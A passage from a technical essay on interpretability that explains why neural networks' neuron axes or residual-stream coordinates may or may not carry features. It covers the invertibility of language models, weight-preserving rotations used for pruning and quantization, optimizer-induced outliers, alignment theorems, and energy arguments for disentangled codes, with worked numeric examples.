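Any one-to-one scrambling of the features is lossless, since someone who knows the scrambling can undo it. An encrypted message is lossless in this sense. Suppose that two features are each either on (1) or off (0). The first neuron stores x₁, and the second stores 1 if the two features differ and 0 if they are the same:

| Features (x₁, x₂) | Stored values |
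|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

All four stored pairs are different, so no information is lost, but no weighted sum with a cut-off can read x₂. The sum would have to exceed the cut-off on (0, 1) and (1, 0), so each weight would have to exceed it. The sum is zero on (0, 0), where x₂ is off, so the cut-off could not be negative. The two weights added together would then also exceed the cut-off, and x₂ would wrongly be read as on for (1, 1). The next layer would need at least one more nonlinear step to recover the feature. In the 45-degree code, one weighted sum is enough to read either feature.

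Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts to a large language model almost surely produce different vectors at the last token, so no information about the prompt is lost. The distance between these vectors is an analytic function of the model's weights, which is a strong form of smoothness. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume, and the researchers constructed weights for which the distance is not zero. Random initial weights therefore miss this set with probability one, and gradient descent does not move them into it. The proof covers smooth nonlinearities such as GELU but not ReLU, which has a corner at zero. The researchers also compared about five billion pairs of prompts per model and found no two prompts that produced the same vector.

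They also recovered prompts from the vectors. Their algorithm works one position at a time, running the model on candidate tokens and keeping the one that reproduces the stored vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the vectors at one layer of GPT-2 Small, taking an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour.

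This does not show that the model can easily access everything in the vector, because a later layer cannot run the whole model on thousands of candidate tokens. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the problem as having one correct answer that is difficult to compute. The theorem also holds before training, when the weights are random and the model can do nothing useful, so losslessness is not evidence that a network has learned to represent a feature. When a probe fails to find something about the prompt, Nikolaou and colleagues are right that the information is not missing, but it may be in a form that neither the probe nor the network can use.

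### Noise and nearly parallel directions

Everything so far assumes exact numbers. With noise, a W that satisfies the rank condition may still be useless in practice. Suppose that the feature directions are (1, 0) and (1, 0.01), so that

h₁ = x₁ + x₂

h₂ = 0.01x₂

The directions differ, so W has full column rank, and the decoder is x₂ = 100h₂ and x₁ = h₁ − 100h₂. But if noise adds 0.01 to h₂, the decoded x₂ rises by 1 and the decoded x₁ falls by 1, so an error of length 0.01 becomes one of length 1.41. Rounding h to one decimal place would erase the second feature if its strength is at most 1.

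Mathematicians call such a matrix badly conditioned, meaning that it stretches some directions far more than others. A rotation is perfectly conditioned. It preserves length, so an error in h becomes an error of the same length in x. The 45-degree code is therefore no more sensitive than the aligned code to noise that is equally strong in all directions.

Sparse codes need a similar condition. Compressed sensing tolerates noise if W roughly preserves the length of every vector with at most 2k non-zero entries. The limit is 2k because two inputs with k active features each can differ in up to 2k entries. Vompa cites a standard version of the result, in which recovery is stable if W changes the squared length of such vectors by less than √2 − 1, or about 41%. With a linear readout, noise adds to interference, so a code with a lot of interference tolerates little noise.

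In language models, how reliably the input can be recovered depends on how far apart the vectors for different inputs are. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that their recovery algorithm still works if the noise at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the vectors for any two candidate tokens. This margin can be small. Among the prompts they compared in Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors of the closest pair were 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last. The algorithm still recovered every token of 50 short prompts from versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with weights reduced to 4 bits.

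### Rotating a trained language model

The argument for the two-neuron example also works in a full-sized language model. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that anyone can rotate the residual stream of a trained transformer and adjust the weights so that every output stays the same. With h for the stream and Q for the rotation, the changes are as follows:

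- The embeddings become Q times their old values, so the stream starts as Qh instead of h.
- Each matrix that reads from the stream gets Qᵀ on its right. In an MLP block, W₁ becomes W₁Qᵀ, and (W₁Qᵀ)(Qh) = W₁h.
- Each matrix or bias that writes to the stream gets Q on its left, so the MLP block adds Q × MLP(h), and the stream becomes Q(h + MLP(h)).
- The final matrix, which turns the stream into scores for the next token, also gets Qᵀ on its right and cancels the rotation.

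Attention blocks work the same way. The new model has the same architecture and number of weights. After a random rotation, a feature that matched one coordinate of the stream is spread over many coordinates, but the model behaves exactly as it did before.

The proof must also cover the rescaling step before each block. In many recent models this step is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and so gives every vector the same length. A rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so rotating and rescaling give the same result in either order. For example, dividing (3, 4) by its length gives (0.6, 0.8), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (−0.14, 0.99). Rotating (3, 4) first gives (−0.71, 4.95), and dividing by its length, which is still 5, gives (−0.14, 0.99) again. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, which would break the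 symmetry, but the next weight matrix can absorb those numbers before the rotation.

LayerNorm, an older alternative, first subtracts the average of the entries from each entry. This removes the part of the vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1), a direction that a rotation would move, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains. For (3, 4), subtracting the average and then rotating gives (−0.71, 0), but rotating first gives (−2.83, 2.83). Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by building the subtraction into the weights that write to the stream, so the model needs only RMSNorm.

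Elhage and colleagues observed that plain word embeddings can be multiplied by any invertible matrix M, not just a rotation, without changing the result if the next weights apply M⁻¹. Fewer matrices work in a transformer because its rescaling step depends on the vectors' lengths, which a matrix that stretched some directions would change.

Small experiments confirm the algebra. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) reports that, in a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a rotation with compensating weights reproduces the outputs to about 14 decimal places, while the same rotation without compensation changes them. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) proves the result for language models and warns that such a change can generally go undetected. Someone could use a rotation to disguise a copied model, although one of the paper's tests still works after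 a rotation.

Changes of this kind are a problem for any measurement that depends on the coordinates. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, studied a related change, multiplying an attention head's query weights by a number and dividing its key weights by the same number. This leaves the outputs the same but changes the gradients, which researchers use to judge how important each head is. In one case, Kim ranked the heads of a text classifier by gradient size before and after such a change and removed the 22 lowest-ranked heads each time. The two lists differed in four heads. One pruned model classified 94.84% of a sentiment test correctly, and the other 50.92%, which is close to guessing. The ranking therefore depended partly on which of the equivalent sets of weights the model used. A claim about a single coordinate of the residual stream would likewise depend on the choice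 of coordinates if the network's function were the only evidence for it.

### What the rotation gains

A well-chosen rotation leaves a model's outputs unchanged and can make it easier to remove parts of the model. *SliceGPT* turns the axes towards the directions along which the stream varies most, then deletes the coordinates that vary least. The deletion does lose information, but it removed up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B while the model kept 99% of its performance on a set of standard tests.

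The other reason is quantization, which means storing numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. A simple 4-bit scheme divides a vector by one seventh of its largest entry and rounds every result to a whole number between −7 and 7. If one entry is much larger than the rest, the small entries are rounded to zero. For example, the vector (7, 0.4, −0.3, 0.2) becomes (7, 0, 0, 0).

We can instead rotate the vector before rounding, so that each new coordinate is half of a sum of the old ones with various plus and minus signs. This gives (3.65, 3.05, 3.75, 3.55), which has no outlier. Rounding gives (3.75, 3.21, 3.75, 3.75), and rotating back gives (7.23, 0.27, −0.27, 0.27). The large entry is now slightly off, but the small ones are still nonzero and have the right signs, and the length of the error has fallen from 0.54 to 0.28.

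*QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to whole language models. It uses Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same size and differ only in sign. The two-dimensional version is the 45-degree example with its neurons swapped. With QuaRot, reducing weights and activations to 4 bits raised the perplexity of LLAMA-2 7B, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 5.47 to only 6.10. Two earlier methods without rotation, OmniQuant and SmoothQuant, gave 14.26 and 83.12.

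Rotations that are equivalent in exact arithmetic can differ in accuracy once values are rounded. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *SpinQuant*, tried 100 random rotations of LLaMA-2 7B. Without quantization, all of the rotated models compute the same function, but at 4 bits the best was 13 percentage points more accurate than the worst on a set of reasoning tests. *SpinQuant* therefore trains the rotation and leaves the underlying weights unchanged. Its measurements also show that training made the stream's original axes unusual, even though the network could compute the same function with any others. Kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, exceeded 200 in many layers and fell to about 3, the value for a bell curve, after a random rotation.

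Later methods find good rotations faster. Makni, Lucas and Mazumder (2026), in *ThinQuant*, calibrated one for Llama-3-70B in under 12 minutes and reached a perplexity of 5.63 at 4 bits, compared with 7.55 for a rival method that took 111 minutes. But lower perplexity doesn't always mean better accuracy. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) describes a learned rotation that improved the perplexity of Qwen3-1.7B from 10.86 to 10.62 while the model's accuracy on a retrieval test fell by 3.6 percentage points. Jokar (2026), in *Transforms for LLM Quantization*, a survey of 200 works, finds that rotations help less with some newer 4-bit formats and can even do harm. The survey also finds that several leading models released in 2025 and 2026 store 4-bit weights without rotation.

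Rounding also limits how precisely one can check that a rotated or rescaled model is equivalent to the original. In *Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026), a rescaling that should have changed nothing produced a drift of about 3% in bf16, a common 16-bit format, so the check had to run in 32 bits.

None of these methods rotates the input to an MLP's nonlinearity. In the rotated model, W₁ cancels the rotation first, so every MLP neuron has the same activation as in the original model. *QuaRot* also rotates the MLP activations, but only after the nonlinearity, where the next matrix, W₂, can undo the rotation. A rotation before the nonlinearity would generally change the function, because rotating and then applying a ReLU gives a different result from applying the ReLU and then rotating.

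## What makes the neurons' axes special?

The freedom to rotate the residual stream ends at a ReLU. To see why, start with a layer that has no nonlinearity. One matrix, W₁, produces the activation vector and another, W₂, reads it, so the output for an input x is W₂W₁x. For any invertible matrix M, the product M⁻¹M is the identity matrix, so we can insert it between the two:

W₂W₁x = (W₂M⁻¹)(MW₁)x

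A network with weights MW₁ and W₂M⁻¹ therefore computes the same function, but its activation vector is MW₁x instead of W₁x. M could be a rotation, a stretch or a matrix of random numbers. Since the function is the same for every invertible M, it gives no reason to expect features along the layer's coordinates rather than along any other directions.

With a ReLU in between, the output is W₂ReLU(W₁x). A change of coordinates A before the ReLU is now free only if some matrix B has the same effect after it:

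ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z) for every z

The next layer's weights can then absorb B⁻¹. Testing three kinds of vector is enough to find every qualifying invertible A. Let eⱼ be the vector with a 1 for neuron j and zeros elsewhere.

1. If z = −eⱼ, then ReLU(z) is zero, so the left side must be zero too. This requires column j of A to have no negative entries.
2. If z = eⱼ, the left side is column j of A and the right side is column j of B. So B equals A.
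3. If z = eⱼ − eₖ, the right side is column j of A, and the left side is the ReLU of column j minus column k. If any row had positive entries in both columns, the left side would be smaller than the right in that row. So each row has only one positive entry.

An invertible matrix of this kind can reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number, but it cannot mix them. Because ReLU(cz) = c ReLU(z) for positive c, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (2026) treats this freedom as an ambiguity to remove before comparing two networks. The multiplier must be positive because, for example, ReLU(−2) is 0, whereas −ReLU(2) is −2.

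Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out the permitted changes for several nonlinearities:

| Nonlinearity | Permitted changes of coordinates |
|---|---|
| None | Any invertible matrix |
| ReLU or leaky ReLU | Reordering neurons and multiplying each by a positive number |
| Sigmoid | Reordering neurons |
| A power, such as x² | Reordering neurons and multiplying each by a non-zero number |

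GELU, which many transformers use, also permits at most reordering and rescaling, according to *Relative Representations* (2024). Godfrey and colleagues proved a converse for ReLU. If every permitted change leaves a finite set of half-lines in place, apart from reordering them, then those half-lines lie along the neurons' axes. They also transformed the weights feeding one ReLU layer of a small image classifier, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. Accuracy fell much further after a random rotation than after a random reordering and rescaling.

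An elementwise nonlinearity thus gives a layer a privileged basis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis the minimal condition for asking whether a neuron is interpretable, but stress that it does not guarantee that features will line up with neurons. For example, the 45-degree code passes through a ReLU intact with a suitable bias, although neither feature has its own neuron.

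### Outliers in the residual stream

In a transformer, the MLP activations have a privileged basis because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. The residual stream should not have one, because every block reads from it and writes to it through matrices. A feature in the residual stream should therefore point in an arbitrary direction. If the stream has d coordinates, a typical coordinate would carry about 1/√d of the feature's length, or about 3% when d is 1,280.

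Trained models do not behave this way. Tim Dettmers, who studies how to run large models at low precision, found that a few coordinates of the stream take values up to 20 times larger than any others. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these large values lie on individual coordinates. They examined a 200-million-parameter model with a stream of 1,280 coordinates, and called any value above 6 or below −6 an outlier. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates produced outliers.

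Because the cut-off of 6 is arbitrary, they also measured the kurtosis of each activation vector. For entries that average zero, this is the mean of their fourth powers divided by the square of the mean of their squares. If half of a vector's 1,280 entries are 1 and the other half are −1, the kurtosis is 1. Changing one entry to 20 raises it to about 73.

With no privileged basis, the kurtosis should average 3. One can pick a random direction by drawing every coordinate from the same bell curve, and a sum of bell-curve values also follows a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. A higher value is evidence of special axes, but a value of 3 does not rule them out, because features whose strengths follow a bell curve would give 3 in any basis. The measured kurtosis was far above 3 in the original coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

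The team then tested two possible causes. The first was LayerNorm, whose averaging step and learned scales depend slightly on the axes. They replaced LayerNorm with a version of RMSNorm that has one scale for all coordinates, to remove this dependence. The model trained equally well, and its kurtosis was, if anything, higher.

The other possible cause, rounding, seems to matter little. Computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes, so keeping large and small features in separate coordinates might help. But randomly rotating the finished model changed its loss (its average prediction error) much less than retraining it from a different random start did.

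Rounding might still matter during training, so they trained two more models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the blocks. Both learned as well as the original, and in both the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3. In the first model, all blocks shared one rotation, and the outliers reappeared in the coordinates that the blocks' weights use. In the second, every read and write had its own rotation, and the outliers nearly vanished in those coordinates too. A transformer evidently doesn't need special axes in its stream. The outliers depend on the coordinates of the weights and become large only when many layers use the same coordinates.

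### How the optimizer selects axes

Elhage and colleagues were left with one main suspect, Adam. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights, and Adam is the usual choice for language models. It changes each weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant. Each weight thus gets its own step size.

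An example with two weights shows how this depends on the axes. Suppose their gradient is (1, 0.1). Ordinary gradient descent moves ten times as far along the first axis as along the second. On its first step, Adam divides each component of the gradient by its absolute value, so it moves equally far along both axes, in the direction (1, 1), ignoring the overall sign. In the coordinates of the 45-degree example, the same gradient is (0.64, 0.78). Adam again moves along (1, 1), but this is now a different direction, (1.41, 0) in the original coordinates. Gradient descent takes the same step in either set of coordinates.

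In *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus (2024) trained a language model with 12 million parameters on simple children's stories, once with Adam and once with gradient descent with momentum. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent. Gradient descent needed about 16 times as many steps as Adam to reach the same loss.

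Caples and Neuhaus's comparison is less conclusive than they claim, because it changes two things at once. Unlike Adam, gradient descent has neither preferred axes nor a separate step size for each parameter. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) separates the two with OrthoAdam, which keeps Adam's running averages but computes them in rotated coordinates. This effectively eliminated the outliers, so the axes along which Adam keeps its averages seem to be the important factor.

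The architecture matters as well. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, varied the optimizer and the normalisation in models with 125 million parameters. One optimizer was AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The other, SOAP, rotates the weights into coordinates derived from the gradients, applies AdamW there and rotates back. Their version of kurtosis compares the typical sizes of the coordinates over many inputs, and equals 1 when all coordinates are equally large. At the same learning rate and ε, the averages across layers were:

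| | AdamW | SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard blocks with LayerNorm | 61.4 | 5.1 |
| Blocks without standard normalisation | 12.0 | 1.2 |

The blocks in the second row include substitutes that keep training stable, and they performed as well as the standard blocks. In seven-billion-parameter models trained with AdamW, average kurtosis exceeded 600 with the standard blocks and stayed below 10 with the second-row blocks. He and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers result from an interaction between normalisation and optimizers that adjust each weight separately.

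This is compatible with the earlier RMSNorm experiment. A normalisation step that treats all directions alike cannot make any axis special, but it may affect how far the outliers grow once Adam has favoured some axes. He and colleagues also found that kurtosis was highest in layers where the vectors for different inputs were most alike. In one layer of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, kurtosis passed 1,000 and the average similarity between inputs passed 0.8.

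More recent work points the same way but rarely isolates the optimizer:

- *Leveraging Second-Order Curvature for Efficient Learned Image Compression* (2026) proves that, apart from very small terms, SOAP should increase kurtosis no faster than an optimizer that adjusts each weight separately.
- *Survey of Optimizers* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens with Muon, an optimizer that works on whole weight matrices. It tolerated 4-bit rounding much better than a model trained with Adam. But its normalisation and embeddings also differed, and the survey warns that the optimizer's share of the improvement is unclear.
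- *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares Muon with Adam for fine-tuning. Muon gave lower kurtosis on four benchmarks, but the differences were small, perhaps because fine-tuning starts from a model that already has its outliers.
- *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) compares architectures. Kurtosis stayed below 10 in models with linear attention, a cheaper form of attention, and spiked above 30 in a standard transformer.

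High kurtosis shows that some coordinates are unusually large, but not what they represent. *S2D* (2026) attributes the outliers' extreme size to Adam but argues that the dominant directions in the model carry meaning. Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that features found with a sparse autoencoder align with the outlier coordinates. Even if both claims are right, the outliers reveal little about the directions of most features, because they made up less than 5% of the coordinates in a typical layer of the 200-million-parameter model.

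### Moving the special axes away from the neurons

The symmetry argument shows which axes a nonlinearity makes special, but not whether training will place anything along them. Bird (2025), in *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, tested this using networks whose special axes differed from the neurons' axes. An ordinary tanh layer applies tanh to each neuron's value. Bird chose other directions, applied tanh to the activation's component along each, and added the results back together. One network had 24 neurons and 48 such directions.

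The networks were small autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input after passing it through a narrow middle layer. Bird trained them on handwritten digits or small photographs. To exclude other sources of special axes, Bird trained without normalisation and used gradient descent with momentum instead of Adam. For each pair of special directions, Bird then rotated a cone through the plane containing both and counted the activation vectors inside the cone at each angle.

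Before training, few vectors fell inside the cone at any angle. After training, the count rose and fell as the cone turned, peaking along the special directions. When Bird repeated the count with the neurons' axes or with random directions, this pattern disappeared. The vectors had gathered around the activation function's axes, even though these were not the neurons' axes.

Some of the special directions also seemed meaningful. In a network trained on photographs, one direction had negative values for ships and aeroplanes and positive values for frogs, horses and deer. Bird interprets this as the difference between sky or water and woodland, but calls the interpretation subjective and picked the examples by hand. Other directions showed no such difference.

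In a second study, *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions* (2025), Bird removed the special axes altogether by comparing two versions of tanh:

Elementwise: f(x) = (tanh x₁, tanh x₂, …)

Rotation-symmetric: f(x) = tanh(|x|) × x/|x|

Here |x| is the length of x. The second version shortens the vector but keeps its direction. It turns (3, 1) into (0.95, 0.32), which is still 18 degrees from the first axis. The elementwise version turns (3, 1) into (1.00, 0.76), which is 37 degrees from that axis. The two versions give the same output for vectors that lie on an axis.

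Bird trained five autoencoders of each kind, with 18 neurons in the middle layer. The elementwise networks' activation vectors gathered in narrow beams along the neurons' axes or the diagonals between them, while the rotation-symmetric networks' vectors spread out smoothly. Bird also counted the vectors close to planes containing two neuron axes, counting a vector once for each plane it was near. The total stayed at about 2,000 throughout training for the rotation-symmetric networks but rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 for the elementwise ones.

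Tanh acted only after the middle layer, so training must have moved these vectors towards the axes by adjusting the earlier weights to suit tanh. A comparison of two versions of leaky ReLU, which has no upper limit, gave a similar result. Some of the deeper rotation-symmetric networks did form clusters, but at angles unrelated to the axes, which suggests that the data caused the clusters.

These experiments show that an elementwise nonlinearity alone can organise a code around its axes, at least in small autoencoders. They do not show that each feature gets its own neuron, because two neurons are equally active on a diagonal beam and neither identifies it alone. Bird also reports preliminary signs that the elementwise networks reproduced their inputs less accurately, possibly because of this organisation.

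Godfrey and colleagues found a related effect in a full-sized image classifier, ResNet-50. They counted how many units matched a labelled concept, then rotated the axes and counted again. The number of matches fell as the axes moved away from the neurons in the normal network, but not in a version without the ReLU at the end of each residual block. ConvNeXt, another classifier with no nonlinearity at that point, had more matches after rotation than before. Both of these networks, though, had far fewer matches than the normal ResNet-50 in any basis.

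Learned weights can create special axes too. An attention head compares the vectors r and s of two tokens by computing rᵀΩs, where Ω is a learned matrix. Ω has two sets of singular vectors. The vectors within each set are perpendicular, and Ω pairs each with one from the other set and stretches the pairs by different amounts. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) trained a toy model with 20 features in 10 dimensions. Its attention head had to respond when one token contained a certain feature and the other contained a second feature. After training, the strongest pair of singular vectors pointed along those two features, which had also become perpendicular to all the other features.

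Franco and colleagues proved that the alignment is exact if the features are spread evenly and the head uses only one pair of them. The evidence is indirect in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, because nobody knows their true feature directions. A few singular vectors account for much of each attention score in these models, as we would expect if the alignment held. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting the weights to match also rotates these vectors, so they can be special even when the stream's coordinates are not.

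### Do hard tasks force networks to share neurons?

A nonlinearity can make the neurons' axes special within one network, but this does not guarantee that two networks trained on the same task develop the same neurons. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that they do under certain conditions. Yamins and Nayebi compare the weighted sums that enter each nonlinearity. Two networks are weakly aligned at a layer if an affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector, turns one network's sums into the other's. They are strongly aligned if reordering and rescaling the neurons is enough.

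Weak alignment allows rotations, but a ReLU can still make it depend on the neurons' axes. Suppose that network A has two neurons with sums z₁ and z₂, and network B has the same sums rotated by 45 degrees. After a ReLU, A's response has kinks where z₁ = 0 and where z₂ = 0, while B's has kinks where z₁ = z₂ and where z₁ = −z₂. An affine map can't move or remove a kink, so if the next layer uses all these neurons, the two networks will no longer be weakly aligned there.

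So if two networks, A and B, are weakly aligned at two successive layers, their kinks must coincide. Each neuron that A uses then has a counterpart in B, apart from order and scale. A ReLU neuron counts as used if some inputs put its sum above zero, others put it below, and the next layer gives it a non-zero weight. A similar proof covers softplus, a smooth approximation of ReLU.

This gives a lower bound on strong alignment. If every network of the given design must use at least m neurons in a layer to solve the task, and A's layer has d neurons, then at least m/d of A's neurons have a counterpart in B. For a layer of 1,000 neurons and a task that needs 700 of them, the share is at least 70%. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m, so the bound is higher for harder tasks. They also prove an approximate version for networks whose layers are nearly but not exactly weakly aligned.

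A further theorem assumes only that two networks are weakly aligned at their last layer. If each layer is also minimal, which roughly means that it has no redundant neurons, the networks must be strongly aligned at the earlier layers too. There are exceptions, but they occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights.

Yamins and Nayebi leave open whether trained networks meet these conditions, but they see no reason to expect training to favour the exceptional weights. On the number of used neurons, they point out that larger language models keep improving, which suggests that the extra neurons are useful. This evidence is only indirect, and Bird found several neurons with nearly the same response in one autoencoder, which suggests that redundancy does occur.

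The approximate version of this theorem also weakens with depth. If the possible error doubles with each layer we go back, it is 32 times as large after five layers, and the bound depends on its square. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated these factors for real architectures, so we don't know how much agreement the theorem guarantees in practice.

Godfrey and colleagues trained two small image classifiers from different random starts, then joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. When they allowed only reordering and rescaling of the neurons at the join, the combined network came within 10% of the originals' accuracy at all but one of the layers they tried. With an unrestricted affine map at the join, the combined network did better and nearly matched the originals. Many of the neurons in the two networks therefore correspond, but the networks are not simply reordered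 copies of each other.

A neuron that both networks share also doesn't have to be monosemantic. The theorems would hold just as well if that neuron responded to both cat faces and car fronts.

For transformers, Yamins and Nayebi derive strong alignment for the MLP neurons and a corresponding match between attention heads. They derive only weak alignment for the residual stream, because no elementwise nonlinearity acts on its coordinates. They use this to explain why earlier researchers, who compared residual stream coordinates in vision transformers, failed to find matching axes. But the theory does not predict the residual stream's outliers. Its theorems concern the networks that can solve a task, regardless of how they were optimized, whereas the outliers depend heavily on whether the network was trained with Adam.

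## When is it cheapest to give each feature its own neuron?

The 45-degree code can pass through a ReLU intact if each neuron has a large enough bias, but the bias keeps neurons active even when no feature is present. Brains use energy on activity, and engineers often penalise large activations or weights in artificial networks. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) proved in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that, for independent features, this energy use or penalty is lowest when no neuron mixes them.

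### The cost of mixing

Suppose a layer's activation vector is h = Wx + b, where x lists the strengths of the features and b contains one bias per neuron. The features are independent, and each has mean zero, variance σ² and a range from −a to a. The layer's energy is the average squared activation, summed over all neurons. Whittington and colleagues require that no activation is negative and that the neurons' variances add up to a fixed number C. Without the second constraint, the layer would use the least energy by staying at zero, where it would carry no information.

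The average of a squared number equals its variance plus the square of its average. Since the features average zero, each neuron's average activation is its bias, so

energy = C + Σⱼ bⱼ²

Only the biases can now change the energy. Neuron j's bias must cancel the lowest value that its weighted sum can take. The sum is lowest when every feature is at whichever end of its range pulls the sum down, and independent features can all be there at once. The smallest sufficient bias is therefore

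bⱼ = a Σₖ |Wⱼₖ|

Squaring this gives the neuron's squared weights plus a product for every pair of different features. Each neuron's variance is σ² times the sum of its squared weights, so the squared weights of the whole layer add up to C/σ². The total is

energy = (1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σⱼ Σₖ≠ₗ |Wⱼₖ| |Wⱼₗ|

The first term is fixed. The second is zero if each neuron has a non-zero weight for at most one feature, and positive otherwise.

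Take two features that are uniform on [−1, 1], so a = 1 and σ² = 1/3:

| | Aligned | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Total variance | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Bias of each neuron | 1 | 1.41 |
| Sum of squared biases | 2 | 4 |
| Energy | 8/3 | 14/3 |

The possible values of the two features fill a square with sides of length 2. In the aligned code, the square extends 1 unit from its centre along each axis, so a bias of 1 makes every activation non-negative. After the rotation, the square stands on one corner and extends 1.41 units along each axis, so the bias must be 1.41. If activations could be negative, neither code would need a bias, and the squared activations would sum to 2/3 on average in both.

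The theorem guarantees only that no neuron mixes features. A layer also reaches the minimum if one neuron tracks one feature and all the others are inactive, even though the layer then does not represent the other features. Several neurons may also track the same feature.

### A layer that must reproduce its input

A second theorem rules out the loss of features. Here the layer receives mixtures of the features, y = Dx, and a readout must recover those mixtures exactly from the activations, as y = Rh + c. In its corrected form, the theorem has four conditions:

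- The columns of D are at right angles to one another and have equal lengths.
- The squared readout weights in R add up to a fixed number.
- No activation is negative.
- The activations are a linear function of the features, plus a bias.

Under these conditions, the layers that use the least energy represent every feature and contain no mixed neurons, even though they never receive the features separately. The condition on R replaces the fixed variance. Without it, a layer could save energy by halving its activations while the readout doubled its weights. The condition on D holds approximately for a random mixture with many more outputs than features. Several neurons can still represent the same feature, since four neurons at half activity use as much energy in total as one at full activity.

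Whittington and colleagues corrected the theorem in October 2026, after Jacob Zavatone-Veth found an error in the proof. The published version required only that the readout weights be finite. Under that condition no layer is optimal, because one can always shrink the activations further and enlarge the weights to compensate. The published version also omitted the condition that the activations be linear in the features, without which the theorem is false.

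The counterexample uses the same two uniform features and four neurons. The neurons compute ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v) and ReLU(−v), where u = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and v = (x₁ − x₂)/√2. For example, the feature values (1, 0) produce the activations (0.71, 0, 0.71, 0). Subtracting the second activation in each pair from the first gives u and v, so the readout can reconstruct both features exactly. Every neuron responds to both features, yet the energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear layer with readout weights of the same total size.

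However, a nonlinear layer that mixes features does not use less energy than a nonlinear layer that aligns them. Four neurons that compute ReLU(x₁), ReLU(−x₁), ReLU(x₂) and ReLU(−x₂) also have an energy of 2/3, and Whittington and colleagues proved that no non-negative layer with this readout size can have less. When pairs of neurons split each quantity into a positive and a negative part, no neuron needs a bias, and the energy is the same at every rotation. A ReLU network can easily form such pairs, so the theorem does not show that its lowest-energy layers are aligned.

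Neurons in the retina often come in pairs of this kind, which neuroscientists call ON and OFF cells. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington (2026) showed in *Convex Efficient Coding* that splitting is optimal for dense codes such as the retina's but not for sparse codes like those in the cortex. The counterexample therefore probably matters most for features that are active much of the time.

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, derive linearity instead of assuming it. In their setting, a network learns to classify inputs whose features follow exponential distributions, so small values are common, large ones are rare and negative ones never occur. If the layer has exactly as many neurons as there are features, every layer that minimises the classification loss is linear in the features. They also prove that, if the total variance within each class is fixed, the cheapest non-negative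 layer among these gives each feature its own neuron.

A neuron that mixes features uses more energy here too. If two such features each have an average of 1 and a variance of 1, a neuron that tracks one of them has an energy of 1 + 1² = 2. A neuron that mixes them with weights 0.8 and 0.6 has the same variance but an average of 1.4, so its energy is 2.96. The weights can't be negative, because the features have no upper limit, so no bias could keep the neuron non-negative.

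In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, layers with a ReLU slowly became aligned on these features. Without the ReLU, or with features spread over a sphere, the neurons stayed mixed, although a linear readout recovered the features almost perfectly. The theorem does not cover layers with spare neurons. With too few neurons, the best layer is not linear.

### Energy penalties and sparsity penalties in trained networks

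The theorems describe the layer with the lowest penalty, which training may not find. Whittington and colleagues first tested whether training finds it in linear networks with one hidden layer of 188 neurons. They mixed six independent uniform features into six inputs and trained the networks to output six other mixtures of the same features. The training loss penalised large activations and large weights, and a ReLU or a further penalty discouraged negative activations. With all these constraints, the hidden neurons divided into groups, one for each feature. When the researchers removed any one constraint, the neurons still mixed features.

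Networks with five hidden layers of ReLU neurons separated the features in every layer when the inputs were linear mixtures. When each input was cubed, only the later layers separated them. This fits the theory, since the early layers have to undo the cubing and cannot be linear in the features, whereas the last hidden layer feeds a linear readout. The constraints also helped on a standard set of images with six known features. Adding a ReLU to a β-VAE, a common disentanglement method, raised its alignment score.

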